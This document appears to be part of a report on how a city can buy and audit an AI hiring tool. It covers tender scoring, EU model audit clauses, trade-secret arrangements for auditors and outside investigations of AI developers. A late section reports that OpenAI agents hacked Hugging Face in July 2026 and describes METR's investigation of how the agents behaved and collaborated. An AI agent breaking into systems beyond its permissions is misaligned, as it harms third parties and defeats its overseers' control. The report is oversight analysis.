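Kuehnert and colleagues rated disclosure as minimal, partial or substantive, and the same three-point scale would work in a tender. The city could give 0 for an assertion or an unexplained refusal, 1 for specific figures without support and 2 for figures it can check. A vendor that won't send its list of inputs but will show it to the auditor under controlled conditions deserves most or all of the marks, because the auditor can still do the audit.

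Scoring is harder when a vendor is willing to answer but can't, because the company whose model it uses won't share the information. The vendor has done nothing wrong, but the city knows no more than if the vendor had refused, so the score should reflect the missing information.

The city also needs a minimum disclosure score. If disclosure carries 10% of the marks and price 40%, a vendor that answers no disclosure questions can still win on price. The city should include the scale and the minimum in the published tender, since public buyers generally can't change their criteria once bids are in. It should also keep every refusal on file, because the auditor may later have to report it as a scope limitation.

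### Purchases that escape review

All of this assumes that there is a tender. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches city governments in other ways. The study covers only seven cities, mostly large ones that the researchers reached through personal contacts, so it can't give a reliable share, but it does explain how AI gets past review:

- **Small purchases.** Staff may buy anything below a set price with a purchasing card. In some cities, the IT department finds out only afterwards, if at all.
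- **Free tools, pilots and donations.** With no payment, there may be no tender or negotiation, and the city accepts the vendor's terms as they stand.
- **Other governments' contracts.** A city that adopts an existing contract often can't add terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used one to save time on a disaster-planning tool, and officials told GAO that they then couldn't require the vendor to do further testing.
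- **New features in old software.** A vendor adds AI to a product the buyer already has. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, got a chatbot it hadn't asked for with its maintenance software.

The last of these could easily happen to the city. Its existing recruitment software might gain a "match score" in a routine update, at no extra charge, and recruiters would start sorting candidates by it. Employees in several of the cities said they had struggled to turn off AI features in software they depended on.

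A price threshold is a poor test of risk, because a free tool can rank as many applicants as an expensive one. The city should review any tool that scores or ranks people, whatever it costs, and require existing vendors to give notice before turning on such a feature. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews separate from purchasing, which can also cover free tools. For free pilots, Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* (2026) suggests asking what the vendor usually charges. A renewal is another chance to negotiate, and Kim and Kesari would make renewal depend on testing.

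### What questionnaires cost vendors

Vendors can fairly complain that these questions take too much time to answer. If 100 prospective buyers each send a different questionnaire and each takes two days to answer, the work fills most of one employee's year, and many of those buyers will never sign a contract. Large companies can absorb that work more easily than small ones, so lengthy questionnaires may favour the vendors that are hardest to bargain with. Vendors also told Kuehnert and colleagues that public records laws could let competitors obtain their written answers.

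A common form reduces the repetition. Vendors that join the GovAI Coalition's registry pledge to complete the FactSheet and keep it up to date, according to the coalition. The city could accept an existing FactSheet from every bidder and send its own seven questions only to the two or three on the shortlist. It should also accept any existing document that actually answers one of those questions. Some vendors suggested standard answers for widely used models, so that they wouldn't each have to describe the same model.

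### What a small buyer can do

Even the largest buyers have to compromise. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that before GSA's AI contract terms were due to take effect in October 2026, the agency made some changes that industry groups had requested. A city with 2,000 applicants has four realistic ways to get more disclosure than it could by bargaining alone.

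In joint purchasing, one government negotiates a contract and others adopt it. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in Kim and Kesari's larger dataset came through one national programme, NASPO ValuePoint. Joint purchasing increases bargaining power and spreads the cost, but if the first contract has no audit right, every buyer that adopts it goes without one. The city therefore needs to get its requirements into the contract before the lead buyer signs. The GovAI Coalition keeps a hub of AI contracts that other agencies can copy or join.

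Five cities with the same tool could hire one auditor to examine its inputs, training data and known faults once, and then calculate each city's selection rates separately. The cities can share the cost of the examination, which is probably the more expensive part.

Findings from another buyer's audit about how the tool works should carry over if the version and settings are the same, but that buyer's impact ratios don't. Often there is nothing to reuse. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, dropped a suicide-prevention tool without recording what it had learned, though it was buying several others for the same purpose. The city may learn more by phoning two of the vendor's current customers than from any registry.

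The city could choose a system it can inspect. A tool that adds up points is the easiest to inspect because the city can calculate any score itself. A language model with downloadable weights, run on the city's own computers, would allow white-box tests and wouldn't change without the city's knowledge, but the city would need someone able to run it. A simple points system may be worse than a complex tool at picking good employees. The vendor of the complex tool should have to show that its tool picks better, with evidence from jobs like the city's, before the city gives up the ability to see how its applicants are scored.

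## Writing the audit clause

Whatever a vendor shows the city before signing describes one version of the tool, and the vendor will probably change the tool during a contract that may run for years. An audit clause lets the city keep checking. It has to specify what the auditor may examine, who the auditor may be, when audits may happen and at what notice, who pays, what the vendor must do about the findings, and what the city may publish. If the contract leaves any of these open, the city and the vendor will have to argue about it when they already disagree about the tool.

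The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a good public text to start from. It is a schedule that a public buyer attaches to its main contract. The Commission describes it as a working document that doesn't express its official position, and its use is voluntary. The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* says the clauses were meant to serve until the AI Act fully applies. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for hiring tools to December 2027, so buyers will need the clauses for longer. A city outside the EU can use them too.

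### What Article 20 of the EU clauses provides

Article 20 (paragraphs 1.60 to 1.66 in the published file) contains the audit right. At the buyer's first request, the vendor must supply all the information necessary to show that it complies with the clauses. It must also cooperate with an audit by explaining its risk management system, making staff available for interviews and letting the auditor into its premises. Interviews help because an engineer may remember details that documents often omit, such as why the vendor dropped a feature or which complaint led to an update. But Article 20 doesn't mention running the tool, so a vendor could argue that a test account is not "information".

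The audit's purpose is also narrower than this list suggests, because it is to assess whether the vendor complies with the clauses. Some clauses require the vendor to examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate measures against them, and test the tool before delivery against metrics and thresholds set in advance. If the buyer asks, the vendor must also test it in the buyer's environment. But no clause limits the gap between groups. If the auditor found an impact ratio of 0.72 for women in clerical jobs, the vendor could reply that it had complied by examining its data and taking appropriate measures.

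The buyer can do the audit itself or give all or part of it to an independent auditor. The clauses don't define independence, and they don't let the vendor veto the buyer's choice of auditor. A vendor could reasonably ask for one exception, for an auditor that also sells hiring tools.

Audits may take place once per calendar year or in relation to any "Substantial Modification". (*A Resource Map* describes the right as applying "at any time during the term", but those words are not in Article 20.) If an audit in March finds a fault and the vendor reports in May that it has fixed it, the city might have to wait until January to check, unless the fix counts as a substantial modification. A change counts only if the vendor did not plan for it in its initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the tool's purpose. The vendor does that assessment itself,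 so it has much influence over what counts. The annual limit doesn't apply to requests for information.

Article 20 sets no notice period, so the vendor could say it needs three months to prepare, and the city would have no contract term to cite in response.

The buyer pays its auditor and also pays the vendor a reasonable fee for the vendor's own work on the audit. The vendor can't suspend its duties over a dispute about that fee. If the audit finds that the vendor failed to meet its obligations, the vendor loses the fee, but the buyer still pays the auditor. For example, if the auditor charged $30,000 and the vendor $5,000, finding a breach would save the buyer only the $5,000. The vendor does the other work that the clauses require, such as writing the documentation, for free unless the parties agree otherwise.

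After the audit, the buyer prepares or commissions a report that records how far the vendor complies and sets a reasonable deadline for fixing defects. A vendor that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The buyer's remedies then depend on the main contract, because the model clauses contain no terms on liability.

That paragraph requires the vendor to fix defects if it has breached its obligations "under this article", which literally means Article 20 and not the articles on data, testing and accuracy. This is probably a drafting slip, and Article 13 separately requires the vendor to correct any non-compliance it has reason to suspect. The city should still write "under this contract" instead, because the current wording could cause trouble.

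The buyer may publish the report's conclusions. An impact ratio is presumably a conclusion, but a vendor could claim that the counts used to calculate it are not, and without the counts nobody can check the ratio.

### Documents, training data and source code

The clauses give the buyer one thing that the AI Act reserves for authorities: the vendor's technical documentation. The vendor must hand it over with the tool, in enough detail for the buyer or a third party to assess compliance. Annex C lists the contents, which closely follow the file that the Act requires, including the account of the training data and the signed test reports. The city would also learn:

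- which version of the tool it has and how that relates to earlier versions
- which ready-made models from other companies the vendor used, how it changed them, and the licence terms
- how much the tool's different parameters matter
- how accurate the tool is for the specific groups on whom the city will use it

An auditor with these documents could start looking for the cause of the 0.72 ratio without opening the model.

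Article 17 sets a surprisingly broad default on training data. The vendor must hand over its own and third parties' datasets on request, unless the parties write "no" for a dataset in Annex B. A vendor that trained its tool on data about other customers' applicants will want to write "no", and privacy law may require it to. The city loses little by agreeing if its auditor can examine the data on the vendor's premises.

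Source code appears only in Article 14.3, an optional term outside the audit article. Article 14 covers explaining decisions to the people they affect. If the buyer includes the option, the vendor's duty to explain extends to the source code, datasets, technical specifications, development method and reasons for choosing the model. The same article lets the buyer disclose this information to affected people as far as they need it. A vendor willing to show its code to one auditor in a locked room has good reason to refuse a term that lets the buyer pass it on. The term also doesn't mention model weights. If answering the audit question requires code or weights, the city should add a right to inspect them to the audit clause.

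For systems outside the high-risk category, the European Commission (2025) publishes a light version with no audit article. This version also omits quality management, the conformity assessment and the option of listing the system in a public register. The vendor must still prove compliance on request and correct faults, but it can refuse an interview or a visit. The light version is stricter in two places. It requires the vendor to help explain individual decisions and to help the buyer assess effects on fundamental rights, while the high-risk version makes both optional. A tool that ranks job applicants needs the high-risk version, and the city could make those two options compulsory.

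### The "empty shell" criticism

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who studies public procurement, argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses leave the hard decisions to the buyer. Article 8 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and refers to Annex G for the figures, but Annex G contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. He calls Article 8 "an empty shell". The annexes on transparency and human oversight are also blank. He found that the 2025 update changed almost nothing of substance.

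He worries more about who fills in the blanks. A buyer without much expertise will probably cite whatever technical standards exist or ask bidders to propose terms, and either way somebody else sets the rules. The few buyers able to write good annexes could have managed without the model clauses. A buyer might also sign them and believe it has dealt with the risk.

The best defence of leaving the annexes blank is that nobody could fill them in centrally. The Public Buyers Community's *EU model contractual AI clauses to pilot in procurements of AI* asks buyers to adapt the clauses to each purchase, and Wall describes them as a library to draw on, since no single set suits every use. The city can't use an acceptable error rate for a parking camera to set one for a system that ranks applicants. But this defence doesn't help a buyer who can't complete the annexes. Sanchez-Graells wants a library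 of developed options for each annex, which would help such a buyer more than further commentary would.

The criticism is less serious for Article 20 than for Article 8, because the city can interview staff and read documents whatever the annexes contain. But the auditor is checking compliance, and if Annex G is blank, there are few requirements to check against.

A guarantee that every job's impact ratio will stay at 0.8 or above would be a bad way to fill the gap, because chance alone would often breach it. Suppose the 2,000 applicants are spread evenly over ten jobs, with 100 men and 100 women for each, and the tool selects half of each sex apart from chance variation. Any one job would show a ratio below 0.8 about 11% of the time, and at least one of the ten would in about 70% of years. Also requiring a z-statistic of at least 1.96 would cut the 70% to about 40%, which is still far too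 often to treat as a breach. Nor could a vendor add points to women's scores to meet the guarantee, because US law bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by sex or race.

It makes more sense for a low ratio to trigger an investigation. The vendor would be in breach if it refused to help or missed a deadline, both of which it can control.

### Canada's and Amsterdam's terms

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, which must then get the necessary terms from vendors. Under its 2023 text, a department that buys proprietary software must receive and keep every released version. The government must retain the right to access and test the system, including old versions, and to bring in outside auditors. The directive applies to systems that make or assist administrative decisions, and the Government of Canada's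 *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts appointments to the public service as such decisions. A federal department buying the city's tool would therefore probably need these terms.

Canada's text is better than Article 20 on testing, because it explicitly includes a right to test and covers old versions, but it has no terms on notice, cost, interviews, deadlines for fixing faults or publication of audit results. The right to test also applies only when a specific audit, investigation or legal proceeding needs it, so a department that wanted to run tests every month might have to argue that each one was an audit.

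The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's 2024 draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the right to test and extended the duty to keep old versions to all software components, proprietary or not. That duty works for software that runs on a department's own computers, but if a tool sends each CV to a language model on another company's servers, the vendor has no copy of the model to deliver.

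The EU's standard clauses are based on Amsterdam's, which date to 2018 (Public Buyers Community, 2023). *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (Prinsen and Naves, 2023) explains that Amsterdam wrote its clauses for Dutch law, so the European draft reused the terms on audits, transparency and data ownership and added requirements from the proposed AI Act.

Amsterdam distinguished technical transparency, procedural transparency and explainability. *Redefining smart city platforms*, a report from U4SSC, a United Nations initiative on cities, defines the first two in its own requirements for suppliers. Technical transparency includes showing the buyer the source code and the model, so the buyer can explain the model to residents. Procedural transparency means disclosing the choices the supplier made, who took part, and the risks and how the supplier dealt with them. The EU clauses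 make source code optional, as a vendor would prefer, and a small buyer may not lose much as a result. A record of choices is easier to supply than source code, reveals less that a competitor could copy, and is more likely to show the city why the tool marks down career breaks.

### What general audit clauses leave out

An audit clause for ordinary software usually gives access to records and premises. Testing a tool that ranks people requires more access than that, and the EU clauses provide only some of it.

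The auditor needs a **test account** to submit invented applications and see the scores. Rerunning a year's applications takes 2,000 queries. Testing five suspected features on 400 applications takes another 2,400, because the auditor scores each application once as it stands and once with each feature changed. With 400 pairs for each feature, the auditor can estimate the average change in score to within about a tenth of the standard deviation of the changes. Repeating both tests after a fix brings the total to 8,800 queries, so an allowance of 10,000 a year would be enough. A vendor may object to the computing cost and fear that somebody will use thousands of scores to train a copy of its tool. An annual limit, named users and a ban on building a competing product address most of these concerns. The contract should also require the account to run the live version and settings, which the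 city can check by resubmitting some real applications.

**Records of each ranking.** The EU clauses require the vendor to keep logs for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end, but real-time access for the buyer is optional. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. These may not include every applicant's score, so the city should name the fields it needs. Three years of records is a sensible minimum, because it could take two and a half years of applications to distinguish a ratio of 0.75 from 0.80. The vendor's best objection is that privacy law limits how long it may keep personal data. The city can address this by taking a copy every month and letting the vendor delete its own.

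**Notice of changes.** Under the EU clauses, the vendor must update the documentation after a substantial modification but needn't warn the buyer beforehand. A vendor that updates its software weekly won't agree to give 30 days' notice of every change, and it shouldn't delay a security fix. The parties can instead require notice only of material changes, defined by their effect. The city supplies 500 past applications without names, and the vendor runs them through the old and new versions. If more than 10 (2%) cross the cut-off in either direction, the change is material. Some language models give slightly different answers each time, so the threshold must exceed the tool's normal variation, which the city can measure during the trial.

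**Old versions.** Suppose an applicant complains in November about a ranking from February, but the vendor replaced that version of the system in June. The auditor can still calculate selection rates from the records but can't test how the February version treated a career break. Old software costs money to maintain and may contain known security holes, so vendors dislike keeping it. A year's access in an isolated test system is a reasonable compromise. If that is impossible, the vendor can warn the city before retiring a version so that the auditor can test it first.

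**Flow-down.** If the tool uses another company's model, that company may hold much of what the auditor needs. Annex C obliges the vendor to describe such models and their licences, but nothing in the EU clauses requires it to pass the audit duties on to the supplier. A small vendor can't dictate terms to a large AI company, but it can name the model and version, forward the documents and change notices it receives, and list what the supplier refuses to provide. It can also use a dated version of the model where the supplier offers one, so that the model doesn't change without warning. The vendor should remain answerable for the rankings whatever the supplier does, because it chose the supplier.

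**Bans on testing and publishing.** A vendor's standard terms may forbid automated queries, reverse engineering or the publication of test results. Database companies have long used such terms, known as DeWitt clauses, to bar customers from publishing benchmarks. An audit right in one document may be of little use if a ban in another takes precedence, particularly if the ban is in online terms that the vendor can rewrite. Vendors fear copying, attacks and unfair comparisons. The city can accept a ban on copying the tool and on tests that would disrupt the live service. It can also give the vendor time to correct factual errors before publication, but the vendor shouldn't be able to block publication. The vendor also needs its model supplier's permission for the tests, because it can't waive another company's ban.

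### A clause for the city

The city's lawyers would have to adapt the clause below to local law. "Material change" has the meaning described above, and the dollar figures are examples.

| Term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| **Scope.** The city may examine whether the tool treats groups of applicants differently, why, and whether it works as the vendor has described. Within 10 working days of a request, the vendor shall supply the list of inputs, an account of the training data, and its bias test results with the counts behind them. | An audit that checks only whether the vendor followed its own procedures |
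| **Auditor.** The city may appoint any auditor that does not compete with the vendor. The vendor may object only on that ground, within 5 working days. | A veto over auditors with a reputation for being critical |
| **Timing.** On 20 working days' notice, the auditor may interview staff and visit the vendor once a year, and again after a material change, a correction or a credible complaint. The city may use its own records and the test account at any time. | A wait until next January to check a fix, and warning of every test |
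| **Test account.** The vendor shall provide an account with the live version and settings that shows scores and accepts 10,000 applications a year without charge. | A demonstration version that behaves better than the real tool |
| **Records.** Each month, the vendor shall give the city every application as the tool received it, with its score, rank, date and version. The vendor shall keep its own copy for three years unless privacy law requires earlier deletion. | Missing evidence, or evidence that only the vendor holds |
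| **Changes.** The vendor shall give 30 days' notice of a material change. It may make an urgent security fix at once and report it within 2 working days. | A new ranking method that nobody at the city knows about |
| **Old versions.** The vendor shall keep each replaced version available for testing for 12 months, or give 30 days' warning if it cannot. | A complaint about a version that no longer exists |
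| **Suppliers.** The vendor shall name any outside model and its version, forward the supplier's documents and change notices, obtain permission for the tests in this clause, and list anything the supplier withholds. It remains responsible for the tool's results. | "That is our supplier's model, and we cannot discuss it" |
| **Cost.** The city pays its auditor. The vendor provides three days of staff time free for each audit, then charges $900 a day up to $4,500. If the auditor finds a serious breach, the vendor charges nothing and repays up to $25,000 of the auditor's fees. | Fees high enough to discourage an audit |
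| **Investigation.** If a group's selection rate for any job is below 0.8 times the highest group's and z is at least 1.96 in size, the vendor shall help the auditor look for the cause and report within 30 days. | An argument over whether a low ratio is a breach before anyone has looked into it |
| **Correction.** The vendor shall correct any breach of this contract within 60 days of the auditor's report. If it does not, the city may stop using the tool, withhold fees and end the contract without charge. | A finding with no consequences |
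| **Publication.** The city may publish the auditor's report and share it with other customers. The vendor has 10 working days to point out errors and mark trade secrets, but may not block publication. | A report that stays in a drawer, and five cities paying for the same work |
| **Priority.** This clause overrides any other term, including online terms, that forbids testing the tool or publishing results. It continues for three years after the contract ends. | A ban hidden in the standard terms, and rights that end before a lawsuit begins |

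A vendor may well refuse to accept all of this from a customer with 2,000 applicants a year. The city could give up site visits first, since video interviews would provide most of what its auditor needs. It could then give up access to old versions if the vendor agrees to warn it before removing each one. The city should give up the monthly records, the notice of changes and the priority term last. The first two are a small burden on the vendor, and without the priority term the city could breach the contract by testing the tool.

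## Protecting trade secrets while letting the auditor work

The audit clause entitles the city's auditor to the list of inputs, a description of the training data and the vendor's test results. The vendor will ask how the city will keep this material from competitors, and if the city has no good answer, it will probably have to accept a narrower clause. Other industries have dealt with the same problem. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible acquirers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

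### What developers are afraid of

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and only after showing that they can keep it safe. The forum is most protective of training data and model weights. It also warns that detailed documents about a model's safeguards could help somebody bypass them, and that an assessor may be unable to repeat a company's tests exactly without learning its techniques.

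Limiting disclosure to the minimum necessary is fair, but often only the developer knows what information exists. An auditor who asks for the list of inputs may never learn that the vendor also has an internal study of career breaks. The city should ask for an index of relevant documents before it agrees on a minimum.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks of giving evaluators different kinds of access. The paper, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Sending queries and seeing test results carry the least risk overall, though even queries can help somebody train a copy of the model. Stolen login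 details, and accounts that stay open after the work ends, make the other risks worse.

These ratings rest on expert judgement, and few of the incidents behind them involved evaluators. The closest case was in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights ended up on a file-sharing network. The study also left out specialised tools, so a hiring vendor can't apply its ratings directly. Several of the recommended controls, such as two-step login and passwords that expire when the audit ends, are cheap enough for any audit.

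### Eight ways to share a secret

The arrangements below run from the simplest to the most technical, and an audit can combine several.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | When the city would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure agreement | Everyday practice | In every audit that involves secrets |
| Access for part of the audit team | In use | One item is far more sensitive than the rest |
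| On-site reading | In use, notably in lawsuits over software | The secret is short enough to read |
| Source code escrow | In use, mainly in case a vendor fails | The auditor may need an old version later |
| Secure environment | In use | The auditor has to analyse training data or run white-box tests |
| Trusted laboratory | In use for face recognition | Several buyers want to compare vendors |
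| Protected hardware | On sale, but audits with it are mostly pilots | The vendor won't release the model and the auditor won't reveal the test |
| Cryptographic proof | Research, for large models | Not yet |

Under a **nondisclosure agreement**, the auditor promises not to reveal or misuse what the vendor shows. This method restricts access the least, since the auditor can read and test whatever the vendor provides. But the vendor's only protection is the threat of a lawsuit after a leak, and badly written terms can stop the auditor from reporting anything useful.

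**Access for part of the team.** One or two named people see the most sensitive material and give their colleagues only their conclusions. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, works this way. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, and they use codenames to discuss them. This leaves fewer people to catch a mistake, so two readers are much better than one. City staff should usually stay outside the group, because public records law may require the city to release documents it holds.

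**On-site reading.** The auditor reads the material at the vendor's or a lawyer's office and leaves with notes. The federal court in Northern California has a model order for this kind of review in software cases. Under the order, the owner puts the source code on a secured computer without internet access, and the other side's expert can ask for paper copies of limited portions. The owner may watch, but only to prevent unauthorised copying.

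Reading works well for a tool that adds up points for a dozen features, because the auditor can understand the whole model in an hour. It works poorly for a large program and is useless for a language model, whose weights are billions of numbers that an auditor can't interpret by reading them.

In **source code escrow**, a neutral company stores a copy of the software and releases it if a listed event occurs, typically the vendor's bankruptcy. The standard contract gives an auditor no access, so the city would have to add an audit or a complaint to the list of events. The auditor could then examine the right version if an applicant complains in November about one the vendor replaced in June. The deposit has to include the model's weights and settings as well as its code, and somebody should check that it runs. The vendor can also give the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that would change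 if anyone altered the deposited file. Escrow can't preserve a tool that sends each CV to another company's model.

In a **secure environment**, the auditor logs into a controlled system, runs the analysis there and takes away only approved results. This makes it hard to copy weights or training data in bulk. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that block exports and log each session. It would be better for a neutral body to run the environment, because a vendor running it can watch the auditor's tests and may delay the results. Whoever checks outgoing files should look only for personal data and listed secrets, so that a table of selection rates can leave the same day.

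#### Handing the software to a laboratory

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tests face recognition software without seeing its source code. Developers send a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using photographs that the developers don't have, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

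In 2019 NIST used this method to compare demographic groups. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. When the algorithms judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. NIST didn't need any developer's training data to find this. Keeping the test photographs secret also makes it harder for developers to tune an algorithm to the test.

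The method is much less useful for finding the causes of a problem, because the laboratory gets neither the training data nor the development records. A developer may also submit a different version from the one it sells, so a buyer has to check that the two match.

Hiring tools have no established equivalent. A university could run one for a group of cities, using past job applications that no vendor has seen, but it would need a lawful way to share them. It would also have to exclude tools that can't run offline, possibly including many of the newest.

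#### Protected hardware and cryptographic proof

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which keeps its memory encrypted even from the person who runs the machine. Before loading anything, the vendor and the auditor check an attestation, a statement signed by the chip that identifies the program it will run. The vendor then loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the test applications. The program outputs only the agreed result, such as a selection rate for each group.

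This method hides the weights from the auditor and the test from the vendor. But the auditor has to settle the analysis in advance, and the vendor must approve a new program before the auditor can follow up an odd result. The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which somebody with physical access to a server could extract its secret keys using less than $1,000 of equipment. A dishonest owner could use those keys to forge attestations, so the machine should belong to neither the vendor nor the auditor.

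A vendor can use cryptography to prove which model produced a score, without requiring the auditor to trust a chip. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each score, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced that score from that application. The auditor can check the proof without learning the weights. These proofs would defeat the swapped responses that Goyal and colleagues simulated.

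The obstacle is computing time. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM, a 2024 system, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proofs for the city's 2,000 applicants would take up to 500 hours. Newer methods may be faster, and a small points-based model would need far less time. A proof also does not establish whether the model is fair. It shows that the vendor used the same model to rank real applicants only if those scores come with proofs too.

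### Terms that can defeat the audit

For a tool that ranks 2,000 applicants a year, a nondisclosure agreement and some supervised reading will usually be enough, though the city then depends on how the agreement is worded.

| Term | Wording that can defeat the audit | Wording both sides could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | Everything the auditor learns during the audit | A list of items, such as code, weights and the points for each feature. Selection rates, impact ratios, methods and the access given are never confidential |
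| Redaction | The vendor may delete whatever it chooses | The vendor proposes deletions and the auditor checks them against the list. A named neutral expert settles disputes in 5 working days. Each gap stays visible, with a description |
| Vendor's review | No deadline, or publication only with approval | 10 working days, after which the auditor may publish |
| Adverse findings | The vendor must agree to the conclusions | The auditor publishes its conclusions, and the vendor may add a reply |
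| Danger | No disclosure to any third party | The auditor may report a suspected breach of law or a serious danger to a regulator at any time |
| Penalties | A large fixed sum for any disclosure | Proven losses, up to the auditor's insurance cover unless the disclosure was deliberate |
| Other work | No work for the vendor's competitors | No building or selling of a competing tool |

The definition of confidential information matters most, because a broad one can cover the audit's results. If it includes all information learned during the audit, a vendor could claim that even the impact ratio of 0.72 for women in clerical jobs is confidential.

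Even a narrow definition of a trade secret leaves one hard case, in which the auditor can't report a finding without revealing part of the secret. Suppose the tool deducts points for a career break and this causes most of the gap. The vendor will say that its scoring rules are confidential, but the city can't explain the gap to applicants without mentioning them. The auditor could publish the effect and withhold the formula, for example by reporting that ignoring career breaks would raise the ratio from 0.72 to 0.83. A competitor would learn that the tool considers career breaks, but not how many points it deducts. The vendor should have to accept that much disclosure.

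Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The buyer should receive the full report too. At least one city official with the power to suspend the tool should be able to read it unredacted, if necessary at the auditor's office.

The law already protects some reports to regulators. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The EU's trade secrets directive has an exception for revealing misconduct or illegal activity in the public interest. But a tool can be dangerous without breaking any law, and an auditor shouldn't have to guess how a court would read the exception, so the agreement should expressly grant the right to report to regulators.

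### *State v. Pickett*

Two sides can accept the idea of confidential access and still be far apart, as they were in a New Jersey murder case. The prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a program that assesses whether a person's DNA is likely to be in a mixed sample. The defence wanted its expert to examine the source code.

The developer, Cybergenetics, offered to let the expert read the code under supervision and take handwritten notes. The expert would face $1 million in liability if the code leaked. The program had about 170,000 lines, and Cybergenetics' co-founder estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The company used this estimate to argue that nobody needed the code, but it also shows how little an expert could have learned in a few supervised sessions.

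The trial judge declined to order disclosure on the defence's terms, but the state's appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021. It ordered disclosure of the code and related records, including those on testing, bug reports and changes to the software. It imposed a protective order, which sets confidentiality rules for the disclosed material, and left the details to the trial judge. The appeals court noted that outside scrutiny had exposed faults in similar programs.

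The city can't rely on *Pickett* to demand access, because the defendant in that case was facing a murder trial, and even a defendant has to show a specific need for the code. The case is still useful in a negotiation, because the court protected the developer's trade secrets by attaching conditions to access instead of refusing it. The city's auditor would probably learn more from the bug reports and change records than from the code. No small audit firm could sensibly sign a contract with a $1 million penalty for a leak.

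### Six days at OpenAI

Three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated OpenAI's part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The terms of their access appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add, covered which models were involved and how the agents had behaved and reasoned. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether its own inquiry and planned fixes were adequate. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about the agents from the report, but very little about the company's controls. OpenAI also set the period under review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. According to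 METR, the period began on 26 June, but virtually all the records METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI says the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July.

The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on what staff gave them. They were originally going to have two days with about 285 records of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and added a set of 1,196 records from a broader search. The researchers then took 100 random messages between agents and tried to trace each to a record. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

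The city's auditor could run the same check. If the vendor supplies a year of scores, the auditor can pick 100 applicants at random from the city's own files and see whether the vendor's data includes all of them.

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that even its own researchers couldn't query it. That may have been a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model to test an explanation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

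OpenAI had no right to redact the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report quoted over 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased others and labeled the paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report explicitly notes.

The researchers also disclosed influences on their report that redactions would not reveal. After OpenAI commented on their draft, they made changes, including to its emphasis and tone. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and said this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their substantive claims. An auditor with a contractual right to return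 has less reason to worry about being invited back.

### What Anthropic removed

METR got much more time at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work between August and October 2026 by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

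In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Readers can't see most of the reasons for this conclusion because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

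That reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. But Anthropic decided what to remove, and readers can't check whether it removed more than necessary. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't tell whether another expert would have drawn a different conclusion from it.

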